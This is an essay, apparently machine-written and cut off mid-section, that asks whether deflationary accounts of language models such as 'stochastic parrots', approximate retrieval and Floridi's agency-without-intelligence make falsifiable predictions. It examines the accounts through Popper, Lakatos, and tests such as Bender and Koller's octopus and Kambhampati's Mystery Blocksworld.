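# Do deflationary accounts of language models make falsifiable predictions?

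## What do deflationary accounts claim, and what makes a claim falsifiable?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and they converse fluently, write software and solve competition mathematics. People disagree about what kind of process produces these successes. A *deflationary account* explains them by retrieval, recombination or interpolation of patterns from the training text, and denies that the model reasons, understands, or both. An *inflationary account* holds that at least some attributions of reasoning, understanding or other mental capacities to language models are correct. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction and adds that commentators often take a side on one capacity rather than all of them.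 For example, someone can deny that a model grasps meaning but leave open whether it can plan.

Critics complain that deflationary accounts are unfalsifiable because they fit whatever a model does next, and so predict nothing. A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Whether a deflationary account meets this standard depends a good deal on which account it is, because the familiar slogans mean quite different things.

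### How developers make a language model

Software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network, made of many simple computing units connected by adjustable numerical weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, after "To be or not to", the token "be" might have the highest probability (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

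In the first stage of training, an optimization algorithm works through a corpus, often trillions of words long, and adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. This stage produces a *base model*, which continues any text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. To generate text, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in.

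Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good replies to prompts, and use people's rankings of its answers to train it to give more helpful and honest ones. The most advanced systems go through another stage, usually reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which they learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These *reasoning models* consistently outperform ordinary ones on reasoning tasks.

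The finished model consists of weights and has no copy of the training text to consult, so "retrieval" has to mean something looser than looking up stored text. The training objective also doesn't settle what the trained network does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that models only predict tokens, and therefore cannot reason, because they learn by predicting tokens. This inference ignores later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of it. The conclusion could still be true, but it needs evidence from trained models.

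### Four deflationary formulas

The crudest deflationary account treats a model as a giant lookup table. It circulates mostly as a dismissive comparison. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists it beside "shallow pattern matchers" and "autocomplete engines", and objects that such comparisons seem to imply nothing more than rote memorization. Its philosophical precursor is a thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by finding each input in a database of all possible exchanges. A "very large and clever team", in Block's words as quoted in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), has worked out every answer in advance. Most philosophers refuse to call such a machine intelligent, however good its replies, and many conclude that intelligence depends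 on more than outward behaviour.

Applied literally to language models, the formula means that every answer was stored beforehand. This claim is risky and false. Millière and Buckner note that models memorize some training sequences verbatim but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training corpus, and that models can memorize only a limited amount. No machine could store an answer for every possible prompt either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens.

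*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper largely about the costs and harms of ever larger models, contains the best-known deflationary description of a language model. It describes a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in training, according to probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The first claim here is that the model produces text by *stochastic recombination*, the joining of pieces of observed language according to learned probabilities. The second is that it does so without reference to meaning. The paper supports the second claim mainly by arguing that languages pair forms with meanings but the training data contain only form, so the model has no access to meaning. Bender and colleagues add that the model produces text without communicative intent,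 a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, and that readers supply the coherence themselves. They also cite experiments that removed spurious cues from comprehension tests, and interpret the results as showing that the systems had exploited the cues and understood nothing.

How much of this is a hypothesis is debatable. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender called the phrase "stochastic parrot" a way "to make vivid" the idea that these systems do not understand. Other researchers have tried to derive a testable claim from it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) sets the phrase aside and defines a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that token co-occurrence statistics and surface-level patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. It also notes that people now apply the phrase to models that differ substantially from BERT, GPT-3 and their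 contemporaries, which Bender and colleagues were writing about in 2021.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024), a computer scientist who studies automated planning, disputes claims about reasoning and says little about meaning. He argues that language models are good at "universal approximate retrieval". A database indexes its records and returns them exactly, whereas a language model rebuilds a completion word by word from probabilities. It therefore can't guarantee to reproduce even an answer from its training data, but it can combine material into something new. He calls such models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each token from the n−1 tokens before it, and he describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3001-gram model.

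On this account, models answer planning and reasoning problems correctly by finding and adapting stored material that resembles the question. Kambhampati denies that they carry out the search or inference needed to establish an answer from first principles. He accepts that they are useful, and recommends using a model to propose candidate plans for a separate program to verify. He also proposed testing whether a model is retrieving or planning by disguising the names in a problem and checking whether performance drops.

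The software engineer François Chollet offers the most permissive formula. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* begins with word2vec, a 2013 system that represents words as points in a space and places words that occur together close to one another. Its makers found that they could do arithmetic with the points, so that king minus man plus woman lands near queen. Chollet says a large language model contains millions of far more complex transformations of this kind, which he calls vector programs. A prompt retrieves one and supplies its inputs. When a user asks a model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the instruction to rewrite locates the program, and the poem and Shakespeare's name are its inputs. Because the store of programs is "continuous, interpolative", a user can also retrieve programs that lie between the stored ones, and so get out "a lot more than you put into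 it".

So under Chollet's formula, models can answer new questions correctly, but they do not understand them. If they understood a request, he argues, it would not matter whether the user wrote "rewrite" or "rephrase", but in practice users have to search for the wording that works best. He has also distinguished applying a stored template from synthesizing a new program for an unfamiliar task. He held that language models on their own could do only the first, and he built the ARC-AGI benchmark around the difference. He calls this picture only a mental model, though, and one of several worth having.

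Deflationary accounts become more plausible and harder to refute as they move from calling a language model a lookup table to calling it an interpolating store. A single correct answer that isn't in the table would refute the first account but not the second, because users can retrieve things from an interpolating store that nobody put there. This change could be an improvement in response to criticism or a retreat from it, and philosophers of science have developed some ways to tell which.

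### Falsifiability and its complications

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if someone can specify observations that would prove it wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). For Popper, a good theory is also risky and has survived serious attempts to refute it. The lookup table account meets the first requirement, but the claim that "models succeed where the pattern is familiar enough" does not as it stands. Nobody has specified how familiar a pattern must be, so a defender can explain any success by saying the pattern was familiar enough.

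The Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that a theory seldom yields a prediction by itself. It needs *auxiliary assumptions*, extra premises about the circumstances. Suppose a deflationist claims that a model answers by approximate retrieval, and assumes that neither the test question nor any close variant was in the training data. Together, the claim and the assumption imply that the model will fail the test. If it passes, at least one of them is false, but the result doesn't show which. The deflationist can give up the claim, or can keep it and blame *contamination*, the presence of test questions or close variants in the training data. Grzankowski and colleagues note that training data are typically proprietary, so outsiders can rarely check. Grzankowski and colleagues also call it a "murky theoretical question" how much a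 test must differ from familiar ones before success on it shows *generalization*, correct performance on cases outside the training data.

Inflationists can defend their claims in the same way. When a model fails a task for which a capacity they credit it with should suffice, the cause may be something other than a lack of that capacity. For instance, models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to tokens, since a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to its letters. This explanation is legitimate because it can be tested. If it is right, models should have less trouble when they receive the letters one by one.

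Surprisal theory, from psycholinguistics, shows how a theory's falsifiability can depend on an auxiliary assumption. The theory holds that readers find a word harder to process the less probable it is in its context. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) proves that, for any pattern of reading difficulty, someone could construct a language model whose probabilities reproduce it, so the theory alone rules out no pattern. Researchers had made it testable by assuming, mostly implicitly, that the relevant probabilities are those of the distribution that generated the training corpus. On that assumption, models that fit the corpus better should predict reading times better. This prediction holds up to a certain model size but fails beyond it, where larger models predict reading times worse. Deflationary accounts have the same kind of problem with the word "similar".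 Until someone specifies which questions count as similar to the training text, almost any success can be explained as retrieval.

Popper disapproved of saving a refuted theory by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions. Imre Lakatos replied that good scientists do so all the time. Copernican astronomy implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift as the earth circles the sun. Astronomers kept the theory even though nobody saw this shift for nearly three centuries, and they were right to, because it was too small for any instrument to detect before 1838.

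Lakatos therefore judged *research programmes*, sequences of theories that share a protected hard core and differ in the auxiliary assumptions around it. In a progressive programme, each new version predicts facts that nobody expected, and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict a comet's return decades ahead, and it came back when he said it would. In a degenerating programme, new versions only explain facts that are already known, or their new predictions keep failing. An *ad hoc rescue* changes a theory to reconcile it with a result that contradicted it, without adding a new testable prediction.

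This standard is more lenient towards slogans than Popper's. Newton's laws alone don't predict what an astronomer will see tonight, and "stochastic parrot" alone doesn't predict which test a model will fail. It is fair to judge the slogan by what its proponents go on to predict with it. A deflationist who attributes a surprising success to contamination, and stops there, has made an ad hoc rescue. If she adds that the score will drop on comparable questions written after the developers collected their data, she has made a new prediction that could fail, and a drop would count in her favour.

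### What a risky prediction can earn

Predictions can be more or less risky, and a numerical example shows why the degree matters. The *likelihood ratio* for a result is the probability one account gave that result divided by the probability its rival gave it. For example, a model might have a 0.05 chance of passing a hard new test under a bold deflationary account and a 0.6 chance under an inflationary rival. Under a vague deflationary account, whose defenders can explain either outcome, the chance might be 0.5.

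| Result | Bold account against the rival | Vague account against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 0.6 ÷ 0.05: 12 to 1 for the rival | 0.6 ÷ 0.5: 1.2 to 1 for the rival |
| Model fails | 0.95 ÷ 0.4: about 2.4 to 1 for the bold account | 0.5 ÷ 0.4: 1.25 to 1 for the vague account |

A pass greatly reduces support for the bold account and barely changes support for the vague one, but a failure adds little support for the vague one. If the model failed five such tests, and the tests were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 76 to 1 in favour of the bold account and only 3 to 1 in favour of the vague one. Only an account that makes risky predictions can gain much support. With these numbers, though, the bold account needs three failures to outweigh a single pass.

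The calculation is informative only if both sides commit to their probabilities before anyone sees the result. Tests of one model on related questions are also rarely independent, so multiplying the ratios will usually overstate the evidence. The arithmetic is the same for deflationists and their opponents. An inflationist who expects success but attributes every failure to bad luck is also, in effect, assigning a probability of about 0.5, whatever number he states.

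### The two charges

Critics make two charges against deflationary accounts. The first is that the accounts can be stretched to fit any result. Grzankowski and colleagues object that "it's just predicting the next token" can be offered equally well as an explanation of any output, so it doesn't help predict behaviour, and people invoke it after the fact. Crediting a model with theory of mind (the ability to track what others believe) at least predicts that it will manage other tasks that require the same ability. The objection is strong against next-token prediction as an explanation, but weaker against Kambhampati's retrieval account, which came with a test. Even so, part of his essay could make the account harder to falsify. He writes that if training on planning problems improved a model's plans, the training would merely have turned planning into approximate retrieval. He may well be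 right about that kind of training, but then no improvement from it could ever count against his account. Mentalistic explanations, too, predict more only if their defenders accept failed predictions as evidence against them.

The other charge is that interpolation removes the distinction deflationary accounts rest on, between retrieving a pattern and generalizing beyond it. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who bases the distinction on the training data, holding that models do well on cases that resemble what they have seen and are unreliable elsewhere. But resemblance depends on the chosen measure of similarity, and Chollet himself grants that interpolation "can lead to generalization". If a rich enough space places every question a model answers correctly somewhere between examples it learned from, then "it only interpolates" is true of every success and rules out no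 observation.

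## Which deflationary claims are empirical, and which are definitions or descriptions?

A claim can be acceptable even if it rules out no observation. "A bachelor is an unmarried man" is a definition, so it needs no experiment. The objection that deflationary accounts predict nothing matters only for accounts meant to explain how models work or predict what they will do, and it is often unclear whether a given account is meant to do either.

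Someone who says "ChatGPT doesn't understand arithmetic" might mean that it will get long multiplications wrong. Someone else might accept that it gets them right, but think that it recalls similar sums instead of working through the digits. A philosopher might hold that nothing understands numbers unless it has counted things, whatever it does with the digits. A teacher might say the sentence to a class as a warning, and be content if the pupils check their answers.

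| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | It will fail at long multiplication | It multiplies long numbers correctly |
| Mechanism | It recalls similar sums | Accuracy holds up on sums unlike any in the training data, or researchers find a part of the network that carries digits |
| Meaning of a word | Understanding numbers requires having counted things | A convincing case of someone who understands numbers but has never counted |
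| Description or metaphor | It is a parrot reciting its tables | The comparison gets important features wrong, or misleads people |

To tell which kind of claim a speaker is making, it helps to ask how they would respond if ChatGPT got every multiplication right, because the wording rarely shows it. Someone who had made a claim about performance would have to withdraw it. A defender of the recall account would want to know which of the problems were in the training data, and the philosopher could keep their claim unchanged.

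### "Stochastic parrot" as a label

In her essay *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (May 2026), Bender writes that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is not an empirical hypothesis, so nobody can disprove it and calling it unfalsifiable makes no sense either. An earlier interview article by Bender, Costello and colleagues also treats the phrase as a metaphor, and discusses its influence on public debate and education.

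This fits her other recent work, much of which is about vocabulary. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) objects that people use the title term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it doesn't. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe computer systems by what people build and use them to do, and to avoid metaphors about cognition. If "stochastic parrot" is part of the same effort, the natural test is whether people who hear it end up with fewer false beliefs about these systems. Someone could run that experiment, but it would test the phrase's effect on people rather than a prediction about language models.

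I think Bender is right about the phrase itself, but less clearly right about the passage it abbreviates.

A noun phrase such as "whale" is neither true nor false, but a sentence containing it, such as "Whales are fish", can be false. The 2021 paper introduced its phrase in full sentences that could also be false. The artist and writer Salvaggio (2026) went through those sentences one at a time, including the paper's three denials, about intent, the world and the reader's mind.

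He accepts the denial of intent, because he thinks any intent belongs to the company that built the model. He qualifies the denial of a world model, allowing that a language model might have a model of "its own world", meaning the patterns in how people write, but not of the state of ours. Connecting it to a live train timetable would make it more useful, but he thinks this would change little about meaning, because the model would receive the train's position as more text. He finds the denial about the reader's mind hardest to accept, because developers use people's ratings to calibrate these systems to an imagined reader.

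The passage mixes several kinds of claim. Researchers can investigate whether a network keeps track of the situation a text describes by examining the network's internal mechanisms. But whether the text is "grounded" when its facts come from a timetable depends on what grounding requires, which they can't determine by examining the timetable.

Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's text could not express communicative intent, partly because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio points out that this is easy to rebut, since much of the web consists of people doing exactly that. He defends the paper by arguing that the data preserve the form of such exchanges but not the intent behind them. That may be right, but it replaces a claim anyone could check by reading the data with a claim about what text can contain.

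Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", published her own clarification in March 2026. She applies the phrase "stochastic parrots" to language models, not to whole AI systems, which can combine a model with other software such as search tools. She also explains that models "parrot" smaller spans of text, selected by how probable they are as continuations, and aren't designed to repeat text verbatim. She says the framing was meant to name the mistake people make when they conclude that a fluent model is intelligent because they associate fluent language with intelligence.

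The restriction doesn't narrow the claims of the 2021 paper, which was about language models from its title onwards, but it matters for people who apply the phrase to ChatGPT. As Mitchell uses the phrase, nothing that ChatGPT achieves with its tools counts against it, and the phrase gives no reason to expect ChatGPT to fail. Her point about fluency is also sound but limited, because a conclusion can be true even when an argument for it is bad.

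Gilestro, a critic of the parrot framing, makes a similar distinction in *The Mimicry Trap*. His strongest claims about intelligence concern tool-using systems and deployed products. He makes weaker claims about chat models and very few about base models. He and Mitchell may disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

### Seven versions of the parrot claim

Other people use the phrase to make all kinds of claims, whatever its inventors intend. A 2026 taxonomy separates seven of these claims and gives a verdict on each.

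| Version | Claim | Verdict in the taxonomy | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Models only reproduce the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in the training data | Refuted | Mechanism |
| Unreasoning | Models lack the internal operations that constitute reasoning | Hard to defend as a blanket claim | Mechanism, or meaning of "reasoning" |
| Optimization artifact | Training produces surface patterns that collapse under distribution shift | Badly weakened | Mechanism and performance |
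| Frozen knowledge | Models cannot revise beliefs, because their weights are fixed | Refuted | Performance, or meaning of "belief revision" |
| Social-normative | Reasoning requires being answerable to others | Valid if one accepts the premise | Meaning of "reasoning" |
| Teleological | Reasoning requires goals, and models have none | Refuted if empirical | Mechanism, or meaning of "goal" |
| Spiritual | Reasoning requires something non-computational, such as a soul | Beyond refutation | Meaning of "reasoning" |

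The Markovian version can be read as a definition or as an empirical claim, and only the empirical claim has been refuted. A Markov chain of order k, like an n-gram model, predicts the next token only from the k tokens before it. Any model that can read at most k tokens at a time meets this definition, whatever happens inside it, so "it is a Markov chain" can be true of a language model without limiting it in any interesting way. The refuted claim is that language models get their probabilities as a simple frequency model does, by dividing the number of times a token followed a given context in the training text by the number of times that context occurred. Most long contexts never occurred in the training text, so a frequency model would be dividing zero by zero, but language models continue such contexts sensibly.

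The frozen-knowledge claim is less clear-cut than the taxonomy's verdict suggests. If it means that models can't use new information, *in-context learning* refutes it. GPT-3 could pick up a task or a fact from its prompt in this way before the parrot paper appeared. But someone could reply that only a change in the weights counts as revising a belief. Nothing a model does in a conversation can refute that definition, though it can still be disputed. A person with severe amnesia can change her mind during a conversation and forget it an hour later, and most of us would say that she did change her mind.

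The author also dismisses the optimization-artifact version too quickly. Its prediction, that competence will collapse when the cases change, is the easiest of the seven to test. He cites expert-level mathematics against it, along with evidence that models form partly coherent representations of the domains they reason about. Success on hard problems is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't show how well that ability holds up when the problems change. Testing that requires varying the problems and stating the size of the expected drop beforehand.

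Arguing from how a system came about has a separate weakness. Gilestro imagines finding the same language model on an extraterrestrial probe, with the same behaviour and internal representations but no record of how it was built. He suspects many people would then think it more likely to be intelligent. He grants that a system's history is evidence about it, but the more directly researchers can examine the system, the less they should need to rely on its history.

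Whether the unreasoning version is empirical depends on which operations the critic has in mind. The psychologist Gary Marcus, for instance, holds that reasoning requires the explicit manipulation of symbols, and researchers can investigate whether a network does anything like this. The taxonomy's author says that some forms of this view become identical to the spiritual version, since no behaviour could refute them. But requiring a particular kind of computation is different from requiring a soul, and evidence about a model's internals could count against the claim that it lacks that computation, even if the model's answers couldn't.

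Whether the teleological version holds depends on the system. Gilestro says that a base model has no goals of its own, but that a model with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing some. Calling this version "refuted" is therefore plausible for agents but much less so for base models.

The taxonomy and Gilestro roughly agree on the social-normative version. If reasoning partly consists in answering to other people for what one says, greater capability alone will not make a model a reasoner. Gilestro treats objections from social practice as legitimate but outside his topic.

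The list has no separate entry for one important claim, that a model's words have no connection to things in the world. Many deflationists believe this. Bender and Alexander Koller made the point in an earlier thought experiment about an octopus that learns language only from the form of messages, and it is also central to the work of the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

### Agency without intelligence

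Floridi argued in 2023 that language models are a new form of agency, able to act successfully without any intelligence. Gilestro reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. Intelligence requires processing mental content or meanings.
2. Language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts, and not on their meaning.
3. Therefore, language models lack intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour.

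Gilestro objects that evidence about behaviour no longer matters to anyone who accepts both premises, because they can dismiss correct answers as sophisticated statistics and explicit reasoning as simulated reasoning. He calls the argument tautological, but says the charge should be withdrawn if Floridi or a defender supports the second premise with criteria that evidence could show a model meets.

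"Tautological" is slightly unfair to the argument's form, because the conclusion of every valid argument follows from its premises. "Mammals have hearts, whales are mammals, so whales have hearts" is valid and still informative, because people can check whether whales are mammals. The problem is Floridi's second premise, which can mean two things. Nobody disputes the weaker reading, that models compute with numbers derived from text, but it doesn't exclude the Possibility that the computation also deals with meaning. The stronger reading, that nothing in the computation amounts to dealing with meaning, does yield the conclusion, but it assumes most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

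Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) defend the stronger reading in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They base their defence on the *symbol grounding problem*, which asks how symbols come to be about things in the world. They say that people ground words through causal contact with things, through bodily experience, and through membership of a community that holds speakers to account. Understanding "grasp", for example, involves knowing what it feels like to close one's fingers around an object. Language models have none of this but learn from text by people who do, so, in the paper's terms, they "circumvent" the problem without solving it. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but doesn't learn that Paris is the capital of France.

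Other philosophers reply that meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another, and that models have representations related in the right ways. Floridi and colleagues accept that models' representations are systematically related, but answer that human concepts get their roles from bodily experience and social norms, which models lack.

Floridi and colleagues also consider an experiment by Wu and colleagues that seems to provide direct evidence of grounding. The experiment separated tokens that described an environment from tokens that people used to talk about it. When the environment contained the matching thing, the models assigned the corresponding word a higher probability than co-occurrence alone would explain. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to particular components in the middle layers, and disabling some of these lowered the probability again. Floridi and colleagues classify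 this as a more complex form of circumvention because they regard an image or a sensor reading as only one more representation.

Gilestro's complaint is persuasive here. Floridi and colleagues say that a system would partly solve the grounding problem if it developed its own causal connections to the world, for instance by moving and sensing in a limited domain. But they don't count robots that do this, because robots process digital representations of sensor data. A human retina also turns light into signals, so using representations can't be what disqualifies the robot. They say robots lack experience, but they don't specify an observation that would show that a machine has it.

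Even so, Floridi can reply that he is defending a thesis about meaning, and that philosophers defend such theses by argument. But argument can also defeat them. Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier described two imaginary cases that persuaded most of them otherwise. The same method can be used on claims about grounding. Suppose a woman paralysed from birth has never closed her hand around anything. If she knows what "grasp" means, as she surely does, then the bodily experience of grasping isn't necessary for understanding the word. Floridi could answer that she has seen people grasp things and belongs to a community of speakers. That would be a fair reply, but his case would then depend mainly on causal contact and social norms.

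Philosophers have disputed both halves of Floridi's thesis. Floridi calls a system "intelligence-free" if it needs no cognitive processes to produce meaningful output, and van Lier argues that current language models do not fit this description. *Transforming Agency* (2024) disputes the other half, arguing that language models are not autonomous agents, and also warns of dangers in the parrot metaphor.

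Gilestro's position also rests on a definition. He counts a system as intelligent if it can reach its goals in many different settings, especially unfamiliar ones, by adapting its behavior. Any system that performs well enough is intelligent by this definition, regardless of grounding. He doesn't claim that every legitimate use of the word must match his, and he asks people with a richer concept to specify it. His definition makes it easy to test whether a particular system counts as intelligent, because one that breaks down in new environments doesn't qualify. But no experiment on a language model could show that his definition is right and Floridi's is wrong.

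### From what a model lacks to what it cannot do

Floridi's thesis sets no limit on how well AI can perform. Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that "act effectively, solve problems, shape outcomes" without understanding. He thinks AI has separated success from intelligence, so he would expect it to succeed.

It is nevertheless tempting to draw limits from a thesis like this. Floridi and colleagues do so when they argue that *hallucinations*, roughly outputs that reliable sources don't support, are inevitable in language models because the models lack grounding. Their formal definitions let us check the inference. For a person with a question, in a situation h, they define P_human(h) as the set of propositions an idealized reader could draw from reliable content. P_AI(h) is the set of propositions people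 would take from the model's output. The model avoids hallucination in that situation when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when everything in its answer is also something the idealized reader could conclude. Nothing in this definition prevents the condition from holding in every situation. Grounding enters the framework as a separate relation between people and the world, and Floridi and colleagues themselves say that it plays no part in their analysis of hallucinations. The human benchmark, too, runs through texts.

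A lack of grounding doesn't by itself make errors inevitable. A pocket calculator has no experience of counting things, yet it hardly ever gets a sum wrong. If language models are bound to hallucinate, the reason must be something more specific, such as gaps in their training data, ambiguous prompts or the random choice of tokens. Floridi and colleagues also list these as sources of failure. But claims about these mechanisms need their own evidence, and the problems would be just as worrying in a grounded model. The claim that hallucination is inevitable also doesn't specify a rate, so it would hold for a model that gave one false answer in ten or one in ten billion.

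A speaker can make the same move in a single sentence. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared using a model to asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives one of a fixed set of answers whatever the question. Her statement is false as a claim about performance. Gilestro describes a study in which six language models rated the credibility of news sources and agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 percent of the time, far more often than a toy that ignored the question would.

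Bender may have meant that nothing in the process is directed at truth, so a correct answer is lucky however often it occurs. High accuracy doesn't refute that. But on this reading, the comparison with the toy gives the audience no reason to expect wrong answers. Her lecture was titled "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot", and that advice depends on a claim about how accurate the answers are, which is much harder to defend than the claim about how the model produces them.

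Sometimes people keep a conclusion after changing their reasons for it. Gilestro notes that Floridi's 2023 article cited brittleness, trouble with simple mathematics and failure to pass the Turing test. Models have since overcome several of these problems, and the case against their intelligence now rests on how they work. Floridi could say that the failures were only illustrations. If so, they were never evidence for his thesis, and their disappearance shouldn't count against it.

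Inflationists can make the opposite mistake by inferring a mental capacity directly from a test score. Gilestro reports that GPT-4 matched or exceeded human participants on some tests of theory of mind, including tests about false beliefs. He does not conclude that GPT-4 has theory of mind, because that depends on what theory of mind requires. A reader who drew that conclusion from the scores alone would be assuming, without argument, that "theory of mind" means whatever the tests measure.

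A deflationist can derive a limit on performance from a definition only by adding a premise that connects the two. Suppose she argues that understanding requires grounding, that language models have no grounding, and that translating a new novel well requires understanding it. These premises imply that language models will translate new novels badly. If a model translates one well, she has to give up at least one premise. Floridi would give up the claim that good translation requires understanding.

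## What did critics say language models could not do, and what happened?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) discussed programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without a single sentence paired with its translation. If these programs became as accurate as programs trained on paired sentences, they wrote, that would seem to contradict their thesis that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. In the next sentence they allowed for another conclusion, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, which would leave their thesis intact.

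Other passages in the paper make claims that are easier to falsify, including some of the most specific predictions any deflationist has made. Kambhampati and Chollet also named tests that they expected language models to fail, and kept running them as new models came out.

### Three plus five, and a bear

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people use it to evoke. Understanding e means recovering i. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Such a system receives expressions but no intents, so they argue that it can't learn which intents go with which expressions.

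So far this is a claim about meaning, but they add that a system trained only on form would also fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and they describe several such tests.

In the best-known example, from Bender and Koller, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one islander's replies, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in his place. It can keep up small talk. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat something her friend used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a base model from 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear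 with a stick and run to the store. They thought it answered badly because it didn't know what the words meant.

Bender and Koller also propose two tests of whether a model has learned meaning that don't require the inventiveness needed for a catapult. Suppose someone trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, but gives it no compiler and no examples of program output. The model should be unable to work out what a program outputs. Or suppose someone trains a model on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs. It should be unable to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests seem unfair because the training data lack what the model would need, and say that this is their point.

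The last prediction is in an appendix to Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU". They asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

This prediction was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. That May, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 got all its two-digit additions right when the prompt contained worked examples. GPT-3 was a base model, so it was the kind of pure language model the prediction covered.

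The failed prediction refutes only a fairly narrow claim, though. "Three plus five equals eight" must appear on the web thousands of times, so even a crude retrieval account would have predicted a correct answer. Bender and Koller expected a wrong one because they assumed that arithmetic requires a model to interpret words in an external world, in this case the world of numbers. They can drop that assumption and keep their thesis about meaning, just as they could with translation.

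People disagree about how many of the other predictions failed. In an online argument, critics of these predictions contended that models had refuted nearly all of them. They pointed to systems that connect a text-trained model to a vision system or a robot, and argued that these work because the model's representations of things like ropes and coconuts already correspond fairly well to the visible world. They also objected that the right answer to the bear question depends on the kind of bear. A person facing one kind of North American bear should use the sticks for defense and to look bigger, while a person facing another kind should play dead. They said models give the right advice once the question specifies the bear.

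Defenders replied that only the arithmetic prediction had clearly failed. The others are about systems trained only on form, and the octopus sees only a small sample of it. An octopus that has read only trivial notes between two islanders probably couldn't help with a catapult, and a child who had read only those notes might not be able to either. A model trained on Java with every trace of inputs and outputs removed probably couldn't run programs. On this reading, the predictions are probably true but uninteresting, because nobody would restrict a real model's training in this way.

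Bender and Koller state on the paper's first page that their claim covers only systems trained on form alone, and they explicitly exempt systems that also train on data specifying how pieces of text relate in meaning. ChatGPT's success with bears therefore doesn't refute their claim, because its training included people's ratings of its answers. The connected vision systems aren't clean counterexamples either, since developers usually train the connection on pictures paired with text.

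The restriction to trivial notes is much harder to find in the paper. Bender and Koller respond to the objection that the web might contain enough text to learn meaning from by saying that the amount of text is irrelevant. GPT-2 had been trained on millions of web pages, and they still attributed its bad advice to its failure to learn meaning. If that explanation is right, no base model should give good advice about bears, or it should at least be very surprising if one does.

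The Java test has a different problem. As Bender and Koller describe it, the test doesn't withhold the information it is supposed to, because GitHub is full of *unit tests*, short programs that specify what another program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn something about the meaning of Java from these, but say that its developers would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them. A cleaner version would remove the unit tests, and probably the comments too.

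The arithmetic prediction was risky, and it failed. The bear and catapult predictions are harder to score. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus would fail the Turing test when the bear appears, because it could no longer pass for the islander's friend, but they don't specify what advice would be good enough to pass. The strict versions of the Java and photograph predictions were never very risky. Bender has kept the general thesis. The outline of her September 2023 lecture *ChatGP-why* (Bender 2023) includes a part on form and meaning and "Why language models don't 'understand'". The thesis may well be true, but restating it doesn't provide a new test to replace the arithmetic test that GPT-3 passed.

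### Blocks World in disguise

Kambhampati took his test from automated planning, where a program can check every answer. In *Blocks World*, one of the field's standard toy problems, blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand can move one block at a time if nothing is on top of it. The solver must list the moves that turn the starting arrangement into a required one.

*Mystery Blocksworld* is the same problem with misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attacking" it, and putting one block on another becomes "overcoming" the first from the second. A block that sits on another "craves" it. The prompt gives all the rules under the new names, and every solution to the original still works once translated.

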